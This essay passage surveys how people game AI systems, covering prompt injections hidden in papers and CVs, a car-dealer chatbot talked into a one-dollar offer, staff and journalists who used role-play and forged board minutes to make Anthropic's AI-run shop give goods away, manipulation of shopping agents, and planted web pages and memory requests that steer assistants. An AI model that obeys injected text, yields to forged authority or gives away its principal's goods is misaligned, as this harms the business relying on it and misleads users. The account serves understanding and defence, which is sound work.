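Under the working definition, the organisers were gaming the reviewers' chatbots, because the reviewers deployed the models and did not intend them to produce the planted phrases. In the organisers' tests, most of the leading models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, which indicates that the technique still worked well in 2026. Authors who ask for praise might have less success, since a model may be more likely to add a harmless phrase than to change its assessment of a paper.

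NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in papers in 2026. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because this breaches confidentiality, but lets them use chatbots for background research. Some researchers objected that the traps damage trust, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence instead gave every paper at its 2026 conference an official AI review alongside the human ones, so a model will read any hidden message an author includes. However, the AI reviews contain no scores, and senior committee members see them first, so a message that manipulated the AI review would still have to get past people.

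### CVs for automated screening

Job applicants hid instructions in their CVs before researchers hid them in papers, according to both Lin and Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. They trace the idea to early 2023, when computer scientists hid text on their own web pages to mislead Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Lin credits Arvind Narayanan with the demonstration that made the threat widely known. Schneier thinks Mark Riedl did it first, when he got Bing to call him an expert on time travel.

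Neither gives figures for how many applicants have tried this or how often it has led to an interview. Hidden messages are harder for outsiders to count in CVs than in papers. Anyone can search public preprints, but applicants send CVs privately to employers, who have little reason to publish what they find. An employer could measure the effect on its own system by running the same CVs through it with and without the hidden text.

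Applicants can also tailor the visible text, for instance by repeating words from the job advertisement. This is harder for an employer to judge than a hidden instruction, because the applicant may really have the skills. If the employer responds by requiring more matching words, it will create the same problem as the lender who raised the cutoff to 650. Qualified applicants who describe their work in their own words will have to rewrite their CVs or miss out on an interview.

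## How do people game systems that talk, play or act?

People can keep trying to game a chatbot, a game-playing program or a driverless car until something works, because these systems respond straight away. A job applicant, by contrast, usually gets one attempt at a screening system and seldom learns why the attempt failed. People often need to know only one thing about how a chatbot or car behaves, such as that the chatbot tends to do what users ask or that the car stops for anyone in the road.

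### Eagerness to please

Companies train chatbots to be helpful, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers people rate highly. A model trained this way tends to go along with requests. This suits a business when customers ask questions, but not when they ask for a lower price.

In December 2023, a programmer named White saw that the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, was "powered by ChatGPT". He asked it to write some computer code to find out how general it was. According to Futurism, it did, and his screenshots brought in other users. One of them, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager at the dealership and told the bot what deal to offer. The Decoder reported that he got it to offer a 2020 Chevrolet Trax for $17,300, down from $18,633, with extras that included a weekend at a resort.

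Another user, Chris Bakke, got the bot to offer him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. According to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville*, he had first got the bot to agree with anything a customer said, and it called the offer legally binding. Futurism reported that the offer did not stand.

About a day after the story spread, The Autopian found that the bot refused questions unrelated to cars, so the site couldn't reproduce the earlier conversations. The evidence for them is users' screenshots. A limit on topics would stop the bot from writing code, but it wouldn't prevent another one-dollar offer, because haggling over a Tahoe is on topic.

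For about a month in 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model was told to make a profit. Unlike the dealer's bot, which could only talk about prices, it could set them. It also chose the stock and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff, over the workplace chat service Slack.

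The staff immediately tried to make the model misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances. But it gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, let others use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away goods from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, the model agreed the point was good. It later announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

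Safety training may explain the difference. Developers teach models to refuse requests for dangerous information, but a request for a discount isn't dangerous, and a model trained to be helpful will tend to grant it. Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree, though it did not test this by running the shop with a differently trained model. The model also lost money when nobody was trying to exploit it. It did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and it priced metal cubes below cost because it hadn't researched them.

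Later in 2025, Anthropic moved the shop to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and reorganised it. A December follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes the changes. The model could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before placing an order. It also had to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. A second AI agent acted as chief executive and approved financial decisions.

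The shop began to make money. After the chief executive arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the chief executive refused just over 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each cost the shop the full price of an item. Anthropic thinks the business may have improved despite the chief executive, which ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

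Staff had also grown tired of asking for discounts, so fewer attempts may explain part of the fall. Some found other tricks. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular choice. The model accepted the claim, then mistook the vote for an election to the job and announced that a member of staff had won.

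In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at The Wall Street Journal try both versions. To Vima, a Greek newspaper that carried the Journal's account, reports that the first version kept to its rules while only a few people were talking to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One persuaded the model, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared that everything was free. Another told the model that it was breaking a company rule he had made up and had to stop charging. The model also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away. It ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

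The second version held out for a while. Then the journalist who had invented the Soviet story gave it forged company papers, including board minutes that suspended the chief executive's authority. Both agents eventually accepted the papers, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs, suggested that the model may have lost track of its goals as it had more conversations. A language model can only consider a limited amount of text at once, and by then much of that text came from people who wanted free goods. If this is right, a shop with many customers is easier to game than a shop with few, even if its customers are no more persuasive. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it offers to the public, so the test may overstate how easily people could game a commercial product.

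The Journal's test only partly fits the working definition. The shop was not meant to give away PlayStations, but Anthropic had invited the journalists to look for weaknesses and praised them for finding some. A customer who used forged documents at a real shop would be gaming it, and probably committing fraud.

### Models that buy and sell for people

In Anthropic's shop, people tried to persuade a model. If customers use AI agents to shop for them, businesses have a reason to find out what persuades those agents. To study this, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft, described in *Magentic Marketplace*. Some agents shopped for customers, and others represented restaurants or building contractors. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

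Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The shopping agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40, so a customer who pays $18 gains $22 if the purchase meets all her requirements, but loses $18 if the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating she asked for.

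To test manipulation, the researchers changed how some businesses described themselves. They tried several kinds of text:

- false awards and certificates
- made-up reviews and claims of popularity
- warnings that competitors were unsafe
- hidden commands to choose this business, either plain or dressed up as an emergency

They then counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hardly affected by any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly averaged less than one payment, though Gemini averaged 1.6 in the restaurant market when the commands were framed as an emergency. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Commands often led these three models to send all their payments to the manipulative business, and false awards and reviews worked well on the two smaller ones.

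Every model had another weakness that a business could exploit without lying. The agents took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the example of the $20 meal, an agent that accepts a first offer of $24 gains $16 for its customer, but would have gained $22 by waiting for an $18 offer.

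A restaurant that learned this and spent its money on faster replies instead of better food would be gaming the agents, even though its offer is honest and customers also value prompt service. A restaurant that simply answers quickly would not be gaming them.

These were simulations with invented customers, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a follow-up from the same group (Huang, Payne and colleagues), gives a reason to doubt that developers have nearly solved the manipulation problem, despite the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suspected that models resist common tricks because training has covered them, and that stranger tricks might still work.

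Researchers reduced the market to one buyer and one seller of coffee beans. The seller had ten beans and valued each at $4, while the buyer had $30 and valued each at $8. Both sides gain at any price between $4 and $8, and a seller who accepts $3 a bean loses $1 on each. The researchers used 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many irrelevant to trade, to generate about 30,000 bargaining strategies. In one, the buyer claimed that a mathematical limit in its payment software prevented it from offering more.

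When two copies of GPT-5 bargained for 1,000 rounds without these strategies, neither ever made a loss. When the buyer used the strategies, GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. A rate of 0.5% would produce about five losses in 1,000 rounds, so the earlier zero is unlikely to be luck. Huang and colleagues think the models had learned to recognise hard bargaining but had no practised response to nonsense, so they engaged with the story instead of dismissing it. Anthropic's shop lost its stock through the same willingness to cooperate. The rates are low for the better models, but a trickster can send thousands of offers and needs only a few to succeed.

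### Trust in retrieved text

Many assistants now search the web before they answer. The software finds pages that seem relevant and passes them to the language model, which writes a single answer from them. The model has learned to treat this text as information to summarise, and it is often poor at judging who wrote a page and why.

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, heard from a search specialist that people were exploiting this. In early 2026 he published an article ranking the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists on his own little-visited website. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating his claim, as he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He also invented several traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping,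 and a Google answer described them as real.

Germain's choice of subject made this easier. Nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating technology journalists, whereas thousands of pages discuss Plato, so one false page would hardly change an answer about him. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title with her own article, the AI still named Germain. He thinks the main reason was that other pages now mentioned his claim, and that even his own BBC report saying it was false helped.

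Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. He also found companies influencing answers about health products and personal finance, where a user might act on bad advice.

Other businesses sell this influence as a service called generative engine optimisation, which means writing web content so that AI assistants will find and use it. It can make accurate information easier to find, but China's annual consumer-rights broadcast in March 2026 showed it being used to promote a fake product. An industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible features and used software to produce more than ten articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked the wristband highly, according to Caixin Global (2026). CGTN (2026) reported that providers do the same for paying clients by publishing large numbers of promotional articles on major platforms.

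In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure one such business. They paid a vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company, which revealed two accounts that published paid content. They searched for other clients those accounts had promoted, found more accounts writing about the same clients, and repeated the process. They listed an account if its behaviour suggested coordination, such as sharing titles with another account or writing about the same obscure brand within a day of at least two others.

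They examined 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms and classed 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion. Most of the clients sold ordinary goods and services. Many accounts presented themselves as news outlets or experts, but those on the video platform Bilibili had a median of nine followers, so the promotions were presumably meant for AI assistants to read. On the main Bilibili accounts, ranked lists of products rose from 16% of the promotions in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Such lists are a convenient source for a model asked which brand is best.

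Tang and colleagues then put shoppers' questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Of the cited pages they could retrieve, 4.5% were by accounts they had identified as part of the network. Including every page that named the client raises the share to 20%, though some of those pages may have been genuine coverage. In a separate test of 14 brands with long campaigns, eight assistants named the client in 52% of answers and a leading brand in the same category in 68%.

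The 52% figure isn't a measure of how much the paid articles contributed, although it looks high for a little-known brand, because some of the brands might have been named anyway. Tang and colleagues describe the figure as an association. A better comparison would be with brands of similar size that had not paid for articles. They have more direct evidence from Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, which twice described one maker of road bikes, a client of the network, as the "king" of the market. Of the 98 references behind those answers, 51 had the brand or the "king" ranking in their titles.

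Paid articles look much like ordinary ones, so a filter that checks articles one at a time will miss many of the paid ones. Tang and colleagues recommend looking for accounts that act together, which is easier for a platform than for an assistant's developer.

Some companies try to add instructions to an assistant's memory of a user. Microsoft (2026) found that websites had added buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a request already typed in. The request asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 such requests from 31 companies, all of them real businesses.

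Microsoft did not report how often the requests worked, but it says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases. Its own assistant now filters known patterns of this kind, separates users' instructions from outside text and lets people see and delete what it has stored. The case fits the working definition less neatly than Germain's web page because it is partly a trick on a person. The company behind the requests doesn't send them to the assistant itself, but gets users to do so without realising.

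Chinese regulators and experts called the practices in the March broadcast "data poisoning" (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*), and Microsoft calls its discovery "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Neither necessarily involved changing a model. Germain's hot dog article became part of the model's input text.

An easy way to tell planted text from a poisoned model is to switch off web search, clear the assistant's memory and ask again. If the false claim disappears, it came from the retrieved or stored text. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training. A search company can remove a planted page or rank it lower, and a user can delete a planted memory, but neither would repair a poisoned model. Removing a page also leaves the model just as likely to repeat false claims from the next planted page.

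### Blind spots in play

People can game a program that plays a board game, even though it isn't trained to please its opponent or accept what the opponent says. The program has learned to estimate which positions are good, and people can steer play towards positions where the estimate is wrong.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is much stronger than the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. KataGo stayed fixed during this training, so the attacking program could keep trying moves until it found something that KataGo handled badly.

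Their first successful attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the strict scoring rules that computers use. Go players objected that people would have scored the same games as wins for KataGo. In a later attack that avoided this objection, the attacking program let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. This attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although the attacking program did not play Go well in general.

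All of its moves were legal, and a person could copy them. In 2023, the Financial Times reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who joined the research team, had studied the method and beaten KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Such rings are rare in normal games, so few may have come up in KataGo's training, where it played against a copy of itself with the same blind spot.

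KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the ring attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Extra training on positions that people had built to show the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
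| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood the new ones. Most of the successful new attacks were still variations on the ring, so the programs had learned to counter particular versions of it but not the ring in general. The defences may still help in practice, because someone without the computing power to train a new attacker has to wait for someone else to find a method that works.

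Beating a Go program this way fits the working definition of gaming only if the deployer did not intend it. Someone who runs KataGo as a training partner may be glad to learn about the weakness, and players have always studied their opponents' habits. A clearer case would be a weak player using the ring trick to get a master's rating from a website that measures players' strength with KataGo.

### Caution on the road

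A driverless car has to stop for people in its way. Pedestrians know this, and some may use it to cross the road sooner.

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analysed the situation as a game of chicken, in which each side would like the other to give way but a collision is the worst result for both. With a human driver, the pedestrian can't be sure that the car will stop. Suppose that crossing now instead of waiting is worth 1 to her, being hit would cost her 10,000, and p is the chance that the car doesn't stop. She gains by crossing only if

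1 > p × 10,000

or, in other words, if the chance is below one in 10,000. A driver who might be drunk, distracted or aggressive does not offer her those odds. A car that she trusts to stop every time does, so she crosses whenever she likes.

Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could act "with impunity" around driverless cars. This might make city centres better places to walk, but it would also slow the cars down and make people less willing to use them. His conclusion is a prediction from a model rather than an observation of pedestrians. It assumes that pedestrians can recognise a driverless car and that the car can stop in time.

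Some people obstruct driverless cars for fun or out of hostility. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020), a study of people who did this to cars that appeared to be driverless, calls it "griefing", a word from online games for deliberately spoiling other players' enjoyment. Obstruction can also expose passengers to harassment. In September 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a robotaxi belonging to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and asked the woman inside for her phone number while the car stayed where it was. A human driver could have reversed, sounded the horn or edged forward until they moved.

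The men used the car's caution to trap its passenger, which neither she nor Waymo intended, so this fits most of the definition. But they may not have exploited learned behaviour. A driverless car learns from examples how to recognise people and predict their movements, but its makers may have programmed the rule that it must not drive into them. A pedestrian who steps onto a marked crossing because the car will stop is also relying on that rule, but isn't gaming the car, because that is how the crossing is meant to be used.

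Two incidents from 2025 are poor examples for other reasons. During protests in Los Angeles that June, crowds surrounded several Waymo cars and set them on fire. The cars' caution may have made them easier to surround, but burning a car is vandalism and would work equally well on a parked one. The same year, the programmer Riley Walz got about 50 people to order Waymo cars to one dead-end street in San Francisco at the same time. This was gaming in the ordinary sense, since everyone used the app as any customer could, but it exploited the system that sends cars to customers rather than the way the cars drive. Waymo temporarily stopped pick-ups nearby in response.

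A company could discourage people from exploiting its cars' caution by making the cars less predictable or less patient. Late in 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo had made its cars drive more assertively so that they could keep up with city traffic. But the cars must still stop for someone who steps out by mistake. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had braked hard, from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and the child had minor injuries. A pedestrian who steps in front of a car on purpose to exploit its caution could be hit too, because even a car that always tries to stop needs time and distance to do it.

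## When is gaming wrong, and whom does it harm?

Knowing that someone has gamed an AI system doesn't settle whether they have done wrong. A pedestrian who games a driverless car by stepping in front of it to cross sooner delays its passengers by a few seconds, while an applicant who games a college's admissions model may take a place from someone else.

Bambauer and Zarsky identify four values that gaming affects. Gaming can make a system less accurate, put some groups at a disadvantage and waste effort, but it can also increase people's autonomy by giving them some control over how others judge them. They don't rank these values, and they find no clear ranking in American law. Credit and insurance law sometimes make gaming easier by requiring companies to be open about how they make decisions, while tax law makes it harder by compelling people to disclose the truth.

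### What gaming costs other people

A deployer usually loses first when gaming makes a score less accurate, but it can pass the loss on. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, recovers nothing from borrowers who default and has no other costs. If 2% of borrowers default, it has to charge about 2% interest to break even. If gaming lets in enough bad risks to raise defaults to 4%, it has to charge about 4.2%, and honest borrowers pay about twice as much interest. When the number of places is fixed, as at a college, gaming directly harms the person who would otherwise have got in, and she will probably never find out why she was rejected.

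In the extreme case, gaming causes so much error that results become arbitrary. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that the system then fails even minimum standards of fairness. If every pupil in a class pasted in keywords and scored 100%, the teacher would learn nothing from the marks.

Gaming can also waste effort without changing any decision. If every applicant takes the same course in test tricks and gains the same 20 points, the college admits the same people as before, but every applicant has paid for the course. The college may then redesign its test, which leads to new courses.

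### When some people can game more cheaply

These harms are more difficult to justify when some people can game more easily than others. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, proved that if gaming is harder for one group than another, the deployer's best rule makes mistakes that favour the group that can game more easily. One of their examples is the SAT, an American college entrance test. Wealthier families can pay for preparation courses and repeat attempts, which may raise a student's score without making the student any readier for college. Hu and colleagues also note that the same expense is a greater burden for people with less money.

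The lender with the cutoff of 600 now has two groups of applicants, and a loan is still worth 1 to everyone. People in the first group still pay 0.02 for each faked point, so they will fake up to 50. People in the second group pay 0.04, so they will fake up to 25. The lender knows this but has to use one cutoff for everyone, because deployers can rarely apply different rules to different groups, especially groups protected by discrimination law.

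The lender would set the cutoff at 650 for the first group alone, as before, and at 625 for the second group alone. A cutoff below 625 would let in unqualified people from both groups, and one above 650 would shut out qualified people from both, so the best single cutoff must lie between 625 and 650.

| Cutoff | Mistakes in the group that can fake 50 points | Mistakes in the group that can fake 25 points |
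|---|---|---|
| 625 | Approves unqualified people from 575 up to 600 | None |
| 640 | Approves unqualified people from 590 up to 600 | Refuses qualified people from 600 up to 615 |
| 650 | None | Refuses qualified people from 600 up to 625 |

Every mistake in the table either helps the first group or hurts the second. If the groups are the same size and their scores are spread evenly, the lender makes the same number of mistakes at each cutoff, because the wrong decisions always cover 25 points in total. A lender that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer any cutoff, although the choice determines who bears the mistakes.

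Helping the disadvantaged group to game can make things worse. Suppose the lender minds refusing a good borrower more than accepting a bad one, so it sets the cutoff at 625. It then offers to pay half of the second group's gaming costs. Both groups can now fake 50 points, so the lender raises the cutoff to 650 and makes no mistakes. Someone in the second group with a true score of 620 used to spend 0.2 to get a loan and now spends 0.6, even with the subsidy. Someone in the first group with the same score used to spend 0.1 and now also spends 0.6. Nobody in either group is better off, and the lender gains only if its better decisions are worth more to it than the subsidy. Hu and colleagues proved that such cases exist, and found that in many of them everyone would have preferred a world in which nobody could game.

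This result is mathematical and doesn't measure what real lenders or colleges do. Like the basic model, it treats every change as faking. It also leaves out people who could game the system but refuse on principle, and who can lose a loan whichever group they belong to. It still shows that gaming can harm people it seems to help.

### When the deployer's purpose is the problem

In these models, the deployer wants to pick the qualified people, and the public presumably wants that too. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption and distinguishes three parties with separate interests: the subject of an evaluation, the evaluator who designs it, and society, meaning public values and the bodies that enforce them.

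In one deliberately extreme example, a law firm invites applicants to play golf because it prefers people from wealthy families, who are more likely to have grown up with the game. Some American law schools offer golf lessons to students who have never played. An excellent lawyer from a poor family who takes the lessons and gets the job defeats the firm's purpose but serves society's interest in fair hiring. A weak candidate who gets the job by lying about her experience defeats both. A screening model trained on the firm's past hires might also learn to favour golfers without anyone intending it, and applicants who found out could take up golf.

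Evaluators can also act strategically at society's expense. Laufer and colleagues cite a study of 200 American colleges and universities in which A grades rose from 15% of all letter grades in 1960 to 43% in 2009. High grades please students and help a university's reputation, but employers learn less from them. A college that describes its admissions as a "holistic review" can also leave itself room to favour friends of its trustees. Laufer and colleagues conclude that gaming may be justifiable when an evaluator did not design its rules in good faith.

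This conclusion is difficult to apply, because somebody has to decide what society's interest is. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that society has no single set of goals, and most people who fail a test can find a reason to call it unfair. Legislation sometimes settles the matter. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that the Affordable Care Act forbids American health insurers to consider existing illnesses when they set a policy's price and terms. A patient who hid an illness from an insurer's model before the Act was withholding a fact that Congress later decided should not affect her premium. But she was also shifting her costs to other customers, under rules that then allowed the insurer to ask about the illness.

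### A right to game

van den Boom (2025), in *The Right to Game AI-Systems*, proposes that people should have a right to game AI systems in areas such as insurance, health and welfare. The proposal is a thought experiment, meant to challenge the usual view of gaming as a threat to the system. On this account, gaming is a legitimate and necessary way for people to resist and contest decisions when systems are opaque and power is unequal.

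A welfare office can inspect its model and change it at any time, while a claimant may not know which facts the model used, whether they were correct or even that there was a model. If she tries different answers and compares results with other claimants, she is doing roughly what an auditor does, and she may have no other way to learn why her payments fell. In the Idaho dispute that Matthews described, the formula for Medicaid benefits was flawed. A recipient who worked out which truthful details raised her benefits and made sure to report them might have recovered only what the state owed her.

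However, her success would not have repaired the formula for anyone else. It might even have hidden the problem, since officials would have seen one fewer complaint. The disclosures Idaho eventually had to make exposed the flaws for everyone. A general right to game would also most help the people who can game most easily, who in Hu and colleagues' model are already advantaged. Van den Boom compares gaming with ethical hacking, in which people look for weaknesses so the owner can repair them. That comparison better supports a narrower right to test a system and report what one finds than a right to keep whatever one gains by gaming it.

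Laufer and colleagues also cite research on search engine optimisation, the business of helping web pages rank higher, where people dispute which practices count as gaming. Changing a page's title from "Our range" to "Men's running shoes" helps the search engine find what shoppers want, but hiding those words on a page about something else misleads it. An article written mainly to attract links from other sites is harder to judge, because readers may still find it useful. The search company can decide what it will penalise, but its commercial interests make it an imperfect judge of what is fair.

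### Users who act together

One user rarely has much influence over a large platform, but a group may be able to change what the platform's model learns. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) credits Moritz Hardt and colleagues with formally defining the idea. The idea grew out of work on "data leverage", which includes data strikes, where users withhold their data to pressure a company.

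*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) describes a model in which a group agrees on one way to edit its members' data, and the platform trains on a mixture of the edited data and everybody else's. A small group can have a large effect if it picks a signal that is rare in the other data. Suppose a music service learns from 100,000 playlists which song should follow another. Fans who own 1,000 of the playlists agree to put a little-known singer's song straight after a particular old track. If only 0.1% of the other 99,000 playlists contain that track, the fans own 1,000 of the 1,099 playlists that contain it, or 91%, and the service will probably learn to recommend the singer's song next. If half of the other playlists contained the track, the fans' share would be only 2%, and they would probably achieve nothing.

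Supporters of coordinated gaming see it as a way for people with little power to bargain. *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions strategies to win more exposure for under-represented musicians and to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) presents collective action as a complement to regulation and companies' own design choices. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that coordinated changes to playlists left other users' recommendations largely the same. It describes such changes as authentic, unlike adversarial techniques, which are often artificial and sometimes malicious.

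A tactic that works only after the platform retrains its model is closer to data poisoning than to gaming. If drivers declined low-fare rides together and a pricing model immediately raised fares, they would be gaming the existing model. Good motives don't change this classification, but they may affect whether the tactic is wrong, as may the honesty of the data. Fans who really listen to the song give the service true information about their taste, even though they coordinated. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) also allows members to change the labels on their data, which could mean reporting things that never happened, and likens such a group to a cartel.

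Groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) reports experiments in which a group's success rate could fall from almost 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when a second group acted too. Companies can use the same methods as fans. The paid accounts that Tang and colleagues traced in China also coordinated what they published, but did so for clients who were not powerless.

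### The Norwegian day traders

In a criminal case, a Norwegian court had to decide whether two day traders, who try to profit from price changes within a single day, could lawfully exploit the way a trading program responded to them. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* identifies them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, who worked independently of each other. Both noticed a pattern in the prices that Timber Hill, a broker, offered on the Oslo stock exchange. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age.

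Timber Hill's program offered to buy and sell certain shares all day and earned the difference between its two prices. After each purchase it raised both prices, however few shares the buyer had taken. In a simplified example, it sells at 100 kroner, buys at 99 and moves both prices by 1 krone after every trade:

- A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100.
- He buys 10 more at 101, 10 at 102 and 10 at 103. The program now offers to buy at 103.
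- He sells 515 shares at 103. The program lowers its price, and he sells the other 515 at 102.

He spent 103,060 kroner and received 105,575, a profit of 2,515. The three small purchases cost little but raised the price at which he could sell the large block. The method also worked in reverse, starting with a sale. It worked only with shares that few other people were trading, and the trader had to finish within minutes, before anyone else disturbed the pattern.

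Prosecutors charged the men with 72 instances of market manipulation between November 2007 and March 2008. The trades had brought in about 400,000 kroner before fees. In October 2010 the Oslo District Court gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated a total of 270,000 kroner from them. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecution appealed, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

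In Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), Judge Webster, writing for the majority, found that the trades met the law's definition of market manipulation. They were likely to give misleading signals about demand, because the men made the small purchases to create a price movement, not to profit from one that already existed. The trades also produced an artificial price. Its short duration didn't matter, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2011, in a case about a price that lasted one second, that the law sets no minimum.

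Webster acquitted them because Norwegian courts may decline to punish conduct that a statute's wording covers but that legislators did not mean to make criminal. The Supreme Court of Norway (2012) calls this the "general reservation of unlawfulness" in its English summary. She gave particular weight to how the market viewed the conduct and whether it had harmed or could have harmed the market.

It counted against the traders that they clearly intended to move the price and had no worthy purpose. But expert witnesses and many people in the market regarded the method as generally accepted. The men had traded openly and given no false information. They were small traders and usually left some of Timber Hill's shares unbought at the lower price, so the experts thought others had not taken the trades as a sign that the shares were worth more. The traders had also exposed an inefficiency, since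 Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices this way.

Webster also thought a firm like Timber Hill might reasonably accept a program with a weakness if the losses would be smaller than the cost of a better one. She was uneasy about using criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to a program that a company had chosen to run, but she reached her conclusion with doubt. Judge Tønder, who dissented, agreed that the trades met the definition but thought they were unlawful. He pointed out that legislators had already made an exception for trades that have a legitimate reason and follow a practice the regulator has accepted, and the regulator had not accepted this one.

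Webster described the program as pre-programmed, so the traders may have exploited a fixed rule rather than learned behaviour. Her point about the firm's choice is weaker for a trained model, because the deployer may not know the model's weaknesses. But the deployer still chooses to use the model and can limit how much the model can lose before a person checks it.

Spoofing, by contrast, shows other people demand or supply that isn't there, through orders the spoofer means to cancel. Finanstilsynet's *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, a decision by Norway's financial regulator, quotes an EU rule that covers placing or cancelling orders in ways that distort the market and make genuine orders harder to identify. When Larsen and Veiby were arrested, Financial Planning's *Norwegian Day Traders Arrested for Cracking Brokerage Algorithm* drew a similar comparison with high-frequency traders who send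 "fake indications of orders".

Larsen and Veiby made real trades and sometimes lost money on them. Their profit came almost entirely from one firm, which could repair its program, whereas a spoofer deceives anyone who relies on the list of orders. The difference is partly one of degree, however. Webster accepted that the pair's activity could have misled other traders, and that only a trained observer would have seen what was happening.

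### Telling wrongful gaming from acceptable gaming

Openness helped the two traders, and gaming is often wrong because it involves deception. A borrower deceives a lender by inventing an income, but not by opening credit cards and paying them off. Gaming can also do harm without deceiving anyone, as when the men stood in front of a Waymo car to trap its passenger. Laufer and colleagues note that the ethics of lying depends on its context. Someone who gives a false surname to a model that rejects foreign names has a better excuse than someone who invents a salary.

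Harm to other people matters more than harm to the deployer, because the deployer chose the system and can change it. Timber Hill accepted a risk when it put its program on the market, but the Waymo passenger had not agreed to let strangers trap her. Harm also grows with the number of people who use a trick. One keyword answer barely affects a school, but the trick can spread through a class in a day and make everyone's marks worthless. A gamer who shares a method may therefore do more harm than one who only uses it, unless she shares it with the people who can fix the system.

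Unfairness in a system can excuse gaming it, but only as far as needed to correct the unfairness. Suppose a marking model gives a pupil ten marks too few, and she adds keywords to gain thirty. The model's unfairness justifies only the first ten. She may not know how many marks she is owed, which is a good reason to appeal to a teacher instead, if she can.

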